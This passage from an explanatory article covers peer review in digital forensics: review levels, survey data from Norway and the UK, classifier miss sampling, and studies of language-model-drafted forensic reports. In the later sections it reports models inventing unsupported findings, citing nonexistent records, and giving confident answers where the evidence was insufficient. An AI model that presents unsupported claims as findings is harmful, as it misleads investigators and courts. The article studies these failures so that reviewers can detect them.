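| 7: Re-examination | The whole dataset, analysed again by somebody new to the case | Evidence that both examiners overlook, and faults in tools that both use |

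Someone without forensic training can do the first three levels of review. A conceptual review requires a reviewer at least as expert as the examiner. It resembles a technical review, but covers less if the reviewer sees the report without the notes.

The misread browser history shows how these levels differ. If the report said that the user had searched for "how to murder your wife" 75 times, the first three reviews would find nothing wrong. A conceptual reviewer might ask how the examiner had confirmed such a striking number, but could not tell from the report that it was false. A sampled verification would expose the error if the reviewer chose this finding and used a tool that read the file correctly. A full verification would be certain to include the finding. If the tool had instead missed a search that the user did make, there would be no finding to verify, and only a re-examination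 could be expected to reveal the omission.

Level 6 therefore catches false positives well but false negatives poorly. The reviewer also starts from the first examiner's findings, so the review is not blind. Requiring a different tool or method does protect against systematic errors.

Bauge and colleagues state that the higher levels are assumed to detect more errors. The assumption is reasonable, because each step up gives the reviewer access to more of the evidence. But the Hierarchy includes no measured error-detection rate for any level, so a manager can't calculate how many more errors a week of verification would catch than a day of reading reports.

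### Checks before the report exists

All seven levels apply to finished work. If the examiner misunderstood the question or copied only part of a device, a reviewer who finds this at the end may have to send the whole analysis back, and the police may no longer have the device. Sunde and Horsman (2020), in *The Phase-oriented Advice and Review Structure (PARS) for Digital Forensic Investigations*, therefore place the Hierarchy within a six-stage procedure that covers the investigation as well as its result.

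The procedure gives colleagues two roles. An Advisor supports the examiner from early in the work, and a Reviewer checks the work later. Checkpoints are meant to catch errors before later steps depend on them. Sunde and Horsman supply templates for briefing the Advisor, for the Advisor's work, and for the review, so each leaves a written record.

An early check could be especially useful when instructions are vague. One Norwegian examiner described being asked to "look at this computer" and said the work became a mess as a result. Before the analysis began, an Advisor could ask the investigators what they wanted to know, whereas a reviewer of the finished report could only note that the question was unclear.

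An Advisor who has helped to plan an analysis will tend to think the plan was sound, so a laboratory with enough staff would do better to give the final review to somebody else. In a unit with two or three specialists this may be impossible, and the file should then record that the reviewer had also advised on the case.

### How often each level is used in Norway and the UK

Between September 2022 and June 2023, Bauge and colleagues surveyed 113 practitioners and managers, 60 in Norway and 53 in the UK. Both groups strongly supported quality control, but the checks they reported doing were more modest. In Norway, 52 of 60 respondents fully agreed that quality control belongs in the work process, as did 34 of the 40 who answered in the UK.

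| Answer | Norway | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed fully or partly that their unit has systematic quality control | 22% | 92.5% |
| Agreed fully or partly that written procedures for it are available | 31% | 82.5% |
| Managers who said all cases go through levels 1 to 4 | None | Half |
| Managers who said most or all cases go through level 5 or 6 | About 5% | About 10% |
| Practitioners who reported no level 4 review in the past year | 36% | 36.8% |

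About a third of respondents in each country said a few cases were re-examined. The great majority of practitioners had done five or fewer reviews at levels 5, 6 or 7 in the past year.

The figures for managers are uncertain because only ten answered in Norway and 12 in the UK. One manager out of ten would be 10%, so the 5% figure presumably averages the answers for levels 5 and 6, which Bauge and colleagues merged. The 60 Norwegian respondents were about a third of the people who did this work in Norway, but the British respondents were probably less than 1% of those who did it in the UK. People who answer a survey about quality control may also care about it more than most.

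Managers described more review than practitioners did, but neither group was necessarily mistaken. Practitioners were asked about reviews they had performed themselves, so if a unit sent every report to the same two reviewers, its other examiners could truthfully answer "none". The managers may also have been describing the written procedure, as Detroit's police department did when it cited its three sign-offs.

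Reviews in both the UK and Norway mostly stop at the report, even though one would expect the UK's stricter requirements to produce more verification. The UK has required accreditation for laboratories that do digital forensic work in criminal cases since 2017, while no Norwegian police unit is accredited. British courts also apply stricter rules on which expert evidence they admit. Formal requirements seem to have made reviews more regular but not much deeper.

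Bauge and colleagues think the main reason is resources, since verification takes more time and expertise than reading. In the UK, private laboratories also compete on price and have little reason to do more than the regulator's minimum. Neither country makes peer review a condition for presenting digital evidence in court, so a laboratory that skips verification may never face direct consequences.

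The respondents' comments support the explanation about resources. In Norway, 59% disagreed that they had enough time for quality control and 27% agreed. British respondents rated their time as fully or partly sufficient, but several contradicted this in their comments. "Demand is so high that we don't have the time or staff," one wrote about doing all seven levels. Another said re-examination was impossible within clients' deadlines. One respondent, however, argued that quality control had already gone too far and was stifling innovation.

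Two British respondents described an improvement that requires few extra resources. Their units assign reviews by expertise rather than rank, so a specialist in Apple systems, for example, checks the work on an Apple device. This makes reviewers more likely to notice technical errors. It may also reduce the deference to senior colleagues that distorted reviews in fingerprint and firearms work, though people can defer to specialists too.

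### Work that never reaches a reviewer

People outside the forensic unit interpret some digital evidence, and none of the seven levels applies to their work. In Norway, detectives have taken over more of the analysis and reporting, so specialists write fewer technical reports that a colleague could review. Bauge (2023), the master's thesis behind the Norwegian half of the survey, links this kind of change to rising caseloads and a shortage of specialists, which bring people without enough training into the process.

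Police in England and Wales describe in *A Ronin Without a Master* how examiners extract the data and return it to the investigating officers, often on a USB stick with a report. The officers then have to work out what it means. One participant called the result a "data dump" to people who do not understand it. A reviewer could approve the extraction at every level and never see that an officer had misread a time stamp.

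Separate teams create another gap in peer review. In her final report as the UK's forensic science regulator, Gillian Tully wrote that digital media investigators had made no significant progress towards the required quality standards. The Justice Gap quotes her as suspecting that some police forces kept these investigators separate from their digital forensics colleagues to avoid those standards. In such cases, extending the existing review to more people would probably prevent more errors than adding another level of review.

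### Norway's trial of conceptual review

Earlier research found that Norwegian examiners chose whether to have their work reviewed, and that the colleagues who reviewed it mainly corrected language. In another study, the digital evidence in reports from 21 criminal cases could not be traced back to its source. In 2022 Sunde and her colleague Olav Dahl started the Quality Control Project to test whether a more systematic review would work. *Beyond error detection* (Sunde, 2025) describes the trial and what the participants thought of it.

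The project translated the Hierarchy and its checklist into Norwegian, invited every police digital forensic unit to workshops, and changed some items in response to comments. Six of the 12 local units and one of the three national units then tried level 4 for six months. Eleven reviewers checked 28 reports, between one and five each. The units averaged four reports each, or about one every six weeks, which fits the participants' statement that specialists write few analysis reports.

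The checklist covers, for instance, whether the report gives enough detail for someone else to repeat the analysis, and whether it considers at least two competing hypotheses, one of them consistent with innocence. The reviewer marks each item green if it is good enough, yellow if it needs improvement, red if it has a critical error, or grey if it is irrelevant or the reviewer did not assess it. The reviewer can also add comments.

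Every report had at least one item marked yellow or red. Most faults were yellow, such as a vague description of the assignment or a failure to separate findings from their interpretation. Red faults included wrong conclusions, missing information about where in the data a finding came from, and failure to verify that the dataset was authentic. Examiners had to correct red items before finishing the report, but some accepted yellow items if they had no time to improve them.

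The checklist was particularly useful for noticing omissions, which people find harder than judging what is on the page. One examiner admitted that reviewers in his unit had never made a habit of asking whether a report should contain something more. Other participants said the written criteria made it less awkward to criticise a colleague, because the reviewer could point to a requirement instead of relying on personal judgement. Several reviewers also began to use the list when writing their own reports.

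Examiners in the trial also disagreed about how much to disclose. Some preferred to say little about their tools and methods, partly because details might give defence lawyers material for what these examiners considered "noise". One examiner had left version numbers out of his reports but changed his mind after discussing it with his reviewer. If somebody later discovers a fault in one version of a tool, a laboratory can identify the affected cases only if the reports name the version. The case for disclosure seems much stronger, since a defence expert's questions are also a form of review.

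One unit already had a routine for commenting on reports in a word processor. Its reviewers kept to that routine and used the checklist only as a reminder, so they did not grade the faults by severity.

A level 4 review can miss errors in the software's output. In the interviews, an examiner described software that wrongly decoded an iPhone's location data and placed the phone in areas where it had never been. Some investigators had relied on these locations. A report could describe the software, its version and its output accurately and still put the suspect in the wrong place. To catch the error, the reviewer would need to know about the fault already or check the location in the raw data, which is a level 5 review.

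Sunde acknowledges that the project did not measure whether the reports improved. The participants volunteered, and she had helped to adapt the checklist. The interviews took place soon after the trial, so it is unclear whether the units kept using the checklist. The number of faults marked on the checklists does not show how many remained. To estimate what share of errors the conceptual review caught, other examiners would have to re-examine some of the 28 cases and count the errors it missed.

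Sunde has since taken the idea to the courts. Sunde and Eiebakke (2025) explain in *Digitale bevis* that, after a training day at Oslo District Court in January 2025, she and a judge wrote a voluntary checklist for judges who have to assess digital evidence. The checklist could help a judge ask about a missing verification, but only long after the analysis is finished.

### A sample of what the classifier did not flag

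Missed evidence becomes a larger problem when software decides what the examiner looks at. Suppose police seize a computer with 100,000 images and need to know which show child abuse. They have good reasons to let a classifier sort the images first. *Applying Artificial Intelligence for Age Estimation in Digital Forensic Investigations* (2022) cites research that links exposure to such material with impaired concentration and secondary traumatic stress, which comes from witnessing or learning about other people's trauma.

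The classifier flags 2,000 images. The examiner looks at only those, rejects 400 as false positives, and reports the other 1,600. Unknown to everyone, the classifier has also missed 980 relevant images, 1% of the 98,000 it did not flag.

No review of the report can reveal those 980 images, because nothing in the report depends on them. A conceptual reviewer could object if the report said that the computer "contains 1,600" such images, when the examiner knows only that the flagged set contained that many. The reviewer could also ask how many images the classifier misses on test material. Both challenges would show only that images might be missing. In a full verification, a second person would look at all 1,600 reported images and confirm that they were correctly identified.

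A re-examination could find the missing images if the new examiner looked at every image. At one second per image, that would take almost 28 hours without a break. Running the same classifier with the same threshold would be faster, but it would miss the same 980 images.

A much cheaper check is to look at a random sample of the images that the classifier did not flag. If 1% of them are misses, each image drawn has a 99% chance of not being one. The chance that a sample of 300 contains at least one miss is:

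1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.049 ≈ 95%

At one second per image, the reviewer would finish in five minutes, and even careful inspection would take perhaps an hour. Most of the images would be harmless, so the reviewer would also see fewer distressing images than when verifying the flagged ones. This check is in effect a sampled re-examination, which the Hierarchy does not include, although it has a sampled form of verification at level 5.

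The 95% applies only if misses make up 1% of the unflagged images, which is easy to confuse with the classifier missing 1% of the relevant images. If the computer held 2,000 relevant images and the classifier missed 1% of them, there would be only 20 misses among the 98,000 unflagged images, and a sample of 300 would probably contain none of them.

| Share of unflagged images that are misses | Number missed | Chance that a sample of 300 contains at least one |
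|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,900 | More than 99.9% |
| 1% | 980 | 95% |
| 0.5% | 490 | 78% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 26% |
| 0.02% | 20 | 6% |

A sample with no misses is therefore good evidence against a large failure but not against a small one. The laboratory can say with about 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the unflagged images are relevant, but that could still be several hundred images. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of only 20 missed images, the reviewer would have to look at about 13,600. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the case. A few hundred more images may not change the charge against a suspect who has 1,600, but one of them could show a victim whom the police have not identified.

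The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every miss. If the reviewer recognised only 80% of them, the chance of detecting a 1% miss rate would fall from 95% to 91%. A reviewer who knows that the classifier cleared all 300 images may pay less attention, which is a form of automation bias. The laboratory could mix in some flagged images that the examiner has confirmed, shuffle the set and hide the labels. The confirmed images would then work like the decoys in fingerprint verification, and the share that the reviewer recognised would give a rough estimate of the share of misses the reviewer would catch.

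Software should draw the sample at random, because a reviewer who picks folders that look interesting cannot generalise from them to the rest. A second sample, taken from images that scored just below the threshold, would probably contain more misses for the same effort. The laboratory has to keep the two samples separate, because the second is a poor guide to the share of misses in the whole collection.

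If the random sample contains three misses, the best estimate is again about 980 missed images, but the true number could plausibly be between about 200 and 2,800. After finding any misses, the examiner could lower the threshold, inspect the newly flagged images, and have a colleague draw a fresh sample from those that remain. The report should give the size of each sample and the number of misses in it, so that readers can judge how many images the search may still have missed.

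## Reports drafted by language models: checking each claim

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can turn the records extracted from a phone into a readable report. Michelet and Breitinger (2024) tried this with the different parts of a forensic report. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites that experiment as showing that the drafts need thorough proofreading and correction. But ordinary proofreading will miss many errors, because an invented finding can be as well written as a true one. Das and colleagues therefore checked drafts one claim at a time.

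### Six reports and 612 claims

The researchers used two Android phones and settled what the evidence would be before any model received it. One was a published test copy of a phone running Android 13. They ran an extraction tool on it, selected 26 sets of data, and decided field by field which values could support a fact and what each time stamp meant. These 702 decisions left 2,192 records, each with its own identifier.

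They then gave the same records and instructions to three models, Gemini, Llama and Qwen. The models were to use only these records, cite them, and state when the evidence was insufficient. For grading, the researchers also had a list, not shown to the models, of 27 facts that belonged in the report.

The researchers split each finished report into single claims. Suppose a report states that the phone's owner called his brother at 15:24. That sentence contains three claims: that the phone made a call at 15:24, that the owner was using it, and that the number was his brother's. A call record could support the first claim but not the other two, yet a reviewer who found the call in the log might approve the whole sentence.

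| Grade | Meaning | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The records support the claim | 424 |
| Unsupported | The records don't support the claim, but don't contradict it either | 163 |
| Contradicted | The records conflict with the claim | 4 |
| Overstated or incomplete | The claim goes beyond the records or omits a necessary qualification | 4 |
| Excluded | The text makes no factual claim | 17 |

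Not counting the excluded text, 171 of 595 claims (29%) were faulty, nearly all of them because they were unsupported. Unsupported claims may be harder than contradictions for a reviewer who knows the case to notice, because they don't conflict with anything in the file.

| Phone and model | Claims | Supported | Faulty | Valid citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test copy, Gemini | 203 | 156 | 47 | 168 of 189 |
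| Test copy, Llama | 142 | 85 | 57 | 0 of 135 |
| Test copy, Qwen | 202 | 175 | 27 | 145 of 189 |
| LG phone, Gemini | 20 | 4 | 16 | None required |
| LG phone, Llama | 20 | 0 | 3 | None required |
| LG phone, Qwen | 25 | 4 | 21 | None required |

All three reports on the test copy included all 27 facts. A reviewer who only compared them with the list of expected findings would have passed all three, including Llama's, in which every citation was invalid. Das and colleagues point out that a citation can fail by giving the wrong identifier for a real record or by referring to a record outside the evidence. An examiner may be able to correct a wrong identifier, but a citation to a record outside the evidence leaves the claim with no source.

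Three doctoral researchers trained in digital forensics and cybersecurity graded the claims, and all three were authors of the study. The original and independent assessments agreed on 494 of the 612 claims. The researchers settled the other 118 by returning to the evidence, with the competing grades hidden until they had recorded a decision. Hiding the grades was sensible, but the two assessments had disagreed on almost one claim in five, so another team might well have reached different totals.

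Each model wrote only one report per phone, which is too few to rank the models or to know whether a second attempt would have been better. All the facts in the public case concerned Google Voice, a calling and messaging service. The Llama model was small and the Gemini model was a "lite" version, so larger models may make fewer errors.

### A phone with nothing to report

The second phone was an LG that belonged to one of the researchers. The models received 65 records from it, and the researchers had decided in advance that none of these justified a reportable finding. A correct report would have said there was nothing to report, but the models produced 65 claims (the same number by coincidence). Seventeen, all from Llama, were not factual claims. Of the other 48, eight were supported, 38 were unsupported, one was contradicted, and one was overstated or incomplete.

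Das and colleagues explain that the models often turned technical records into findings, even though they were instructed to state when the evidence was insufficient. The presence of a file or a time stamp does not by itself establish who used a phone or what they intended.

The researchers designed this case as a stress test and set the rule that nothing was reportable. The phone did contain data, including 505 files they had copied and checked, so some of the 38 unsupported claims may have been true. Any true ones still did not belong in the report, because the records supplied to the models did not establish them.

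### Right answers without support

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a finding is right but unsupported. The study used logs from AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by operating other software, which here was a simulated bank. For example, an investigator looking into a suspicious payment might want to know where the agent got the account number.

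In one case, an agent read a bill and then sent a payment. Suppose a report states that the agent cited the bill as its source for the account number. A reviewer can trace that sentence to its source in four steps:

1. Find the payment in the log and note the account number. The payment is the agent's second action, act-02.
2. Search the earlier records for the same number. It appears in act-01.result, which is the text of the bill. (The bank's response to the payment also contains the number, but it came too late to be the source.)
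3. Read the citation that the agent saved with the payment, which is "in-3".
4. Look up in-3 in the table that links citations to records. Its row points to act-01.result, so the agent did cite the bill.

Without the table, the reviewer cannot get past step 3. The bill contains the right number and is the obvious candidate, but nothing in the file establishes that in-3 refers to it.

Yun and colleagues gave 64 cases to two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, once with the table and once without it. They mechanically scored each answer on whether it matched the complete log, which the models did not have, and on whether the records supplied justified it. When those records could not settle the question, the only justified answer was that the evidence was insufficient.

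| Reader | Table supplied | Answers that matched the full log | Answers justified by the records supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | No | 43 of 64 | 38 of 64 |
| Luna | Yes | 49 of 64 | 49 of 64 |
| Sonnet | No | 46 of 64 | 26 of 64 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 49 of 64 | 49 of 64 |

In 28 of the cases, nobody could have answered the question without the table. Sonnet still gave a definite answer in 26 of them, and 22 were right. Luna did so in 21, and 12 were right. A reviewer who checked only the answers against the full log would have passed all 34 correct guesses. In casework there is usually no full log to check against, and Sonnet's four wrong guesses would have looked exactly like its 22 right ones. A reviewer can find out that the right answers came from an unreliable method only by asking for the record behind each answer.

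A second reader would not have solved the problem, because without the table, Luna and Sonnet both gave the right but unsupported answer in 11 cases. A laboratory might find their agreement reassuring, but it would still need the missing record.

Each model still gave 15 unjustified answers when supplied with the table. A simple program that matched text and looked up rows gave the justified answer in all 64 cases, with and without the table. Conventional software therefore seems better than a language model for checking whether a citation leads to the right record.

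The 64 cases came from only 13 tasks in one simulated bank, and each model answered once under each condition. The tables were missing because the researchers removed them, so the study does not show how often real logs lack them. No human investigators took part, and people might be more willing than these models to leave a question open.

### What a fixed identifier establishes

Yun and colleagues recommend that laboratories preserve the links between citations and records. *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (Khatiwala, Addai and Xu, 2025) describes a system that gives every item a fixed identifier before a language model processes it. In one identifier, 9f97eac5_UserStore_114, the first eight characters come from a hash of the phone's ID and the database file's location and name. The rest specifies row 114 of the UserStore table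 in a Snapchat database. GPT-4 then extracted names, email addresses, searches and other items from the rows, and each item kept the identifier of its row.

The researchers tested the system on a phone image from a competition run by Cellebrite, a forensic software company, and used the competition's solutions and expert analysis as the answer key. The model extracted 42 items from 2,000 rows, and 40 were correct. All 42 items, including the two incorrect ones, kept their identifiers.

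The system then proposed 72 links between items, and four were wrong. One linked an email address to Twitter activity, although no log supported this. A reviewer could use the identifiers to find the source rows, but the error was in the inference that connected the items.

An identifier also does not show that the model copied the row correctly. The Snapchat row printed in the paper has an email address beginning "heisenbergercarro", while the model's cleaned-up version begins "heisenbergcarro". This may be only a misprint. But if the model did drop two letters, the identifier would be unchanged, so a reviewer would have to open row 114 to notice the error.

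The system calculates the hash from the database's location and name, so the identifier would also stay the same if somebody edited the row. The laboratory still needs an ordinary hash of the file's contents to detect such an edit.

The reported figures are less informative about missed evidence. Khatiwala and colleagues report a recall of 100%, but they calculated it by assuming that the model missed nothing. They also tested the model on only a sample of rows from one phone.

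*Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes a system for summarising news articles that guarantees every sentence can be traced to a specific passage. The system cannot guarantee that the passage supports the sentence, so somebody still has to read both.

### The reviewer's procedure and its cost

Together, these studies imply a procedure for reviewing a drafted report:

1. Before generating the draft, freeze the records and their identifiers, and have an examiner list the findings that the report should contain.
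2. Split the draft into single claims.
3. Follow each citation to its record. Software can reject identifiers that do not exist.
4. Read the record and grade the claim without seeing anyone else's grade. If a necessary link is missing, mark the claim as unresolved, however plausible it is.
5. Compare the draft with the examiner's list to find omissions.

Step 3 would have stopped Llama's report on the test copy, but step 5 on its own would have passed it. Step 5 is also the hardest to do well in casework. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that in legal drafting, a text doesn't show what it leaves out, so finding an omission means redoing the work, as in the re-examination at the top of the Peer Review Hierarchy.

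The three reports on the test copy contained 182 claims on average. Das and colleagues did not measure how long checking took, but Guan timed people who checked claims in news summaries. They needed 31 seconds per claim when the citation led to a passage, and nine seconds when it led to the exact words. At those speeds, one reviewer would need about 94 minutes to check 182 claims with citations to passages, or 27 minutes with citations to the exact words. Database rows are harder to read than news articles, so a forensic reviewer would probably need longer. A second, independent grader would double the total time.

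Checking claims without usable citations costs much more. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) spent about $7.50 per claim to have three annotators check statements against web sources from scratch. At that price, checking 182 claims would cost about $1,365. The 702 decisions that Das and colleagues made while preparing the evidence are additional work, though a laboratory would have to make some of them for a report written by hand too.

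Many laboratories already struggle to find time for verification, and a reviewer checking a generated draft may use up the time it saved the writer. Asking for a shorter draft may be the easiest way to reduce the checking. The three reports on the test copy contained almost seven claims for each of the 27 facts they needed to convey.

Software could also check the claims first, much as other language models have audited image detectors. *GANDR* (2026) describes such a tool for legal answers. Two law-trained annotators, who could not see the tool's verdicts, graded 148 of the claims it had checked. The tool flagged 87.5% of the claims they questioned, and they agreed with about 80% of its flags. If it performed equally well on an average report from the test copy, which had about 44 faulty claims, the reviewer would read about 48 flagged claims instead of all 182, but the tool would miss five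 or six of the faulty ones.

The real number of misses could be higher, because the annotators saw only the claims that the tool had separated out and could not notice any it had dropped. Claims of absence, such as "the phone contained no deleted messages", are also known to be hard to check, and they are common in forensic reports. Niwa and colleagues tested six language models as fact-checkers, and all six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supporting details.

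Software should therefore not be the only check on a report's main findings. A person should check every claim that bears directly on the case, while software sorts the supporting details. The reviewer can then check a random sample of the details that the software passed, just as they would sample the images that a classifier did not flag.
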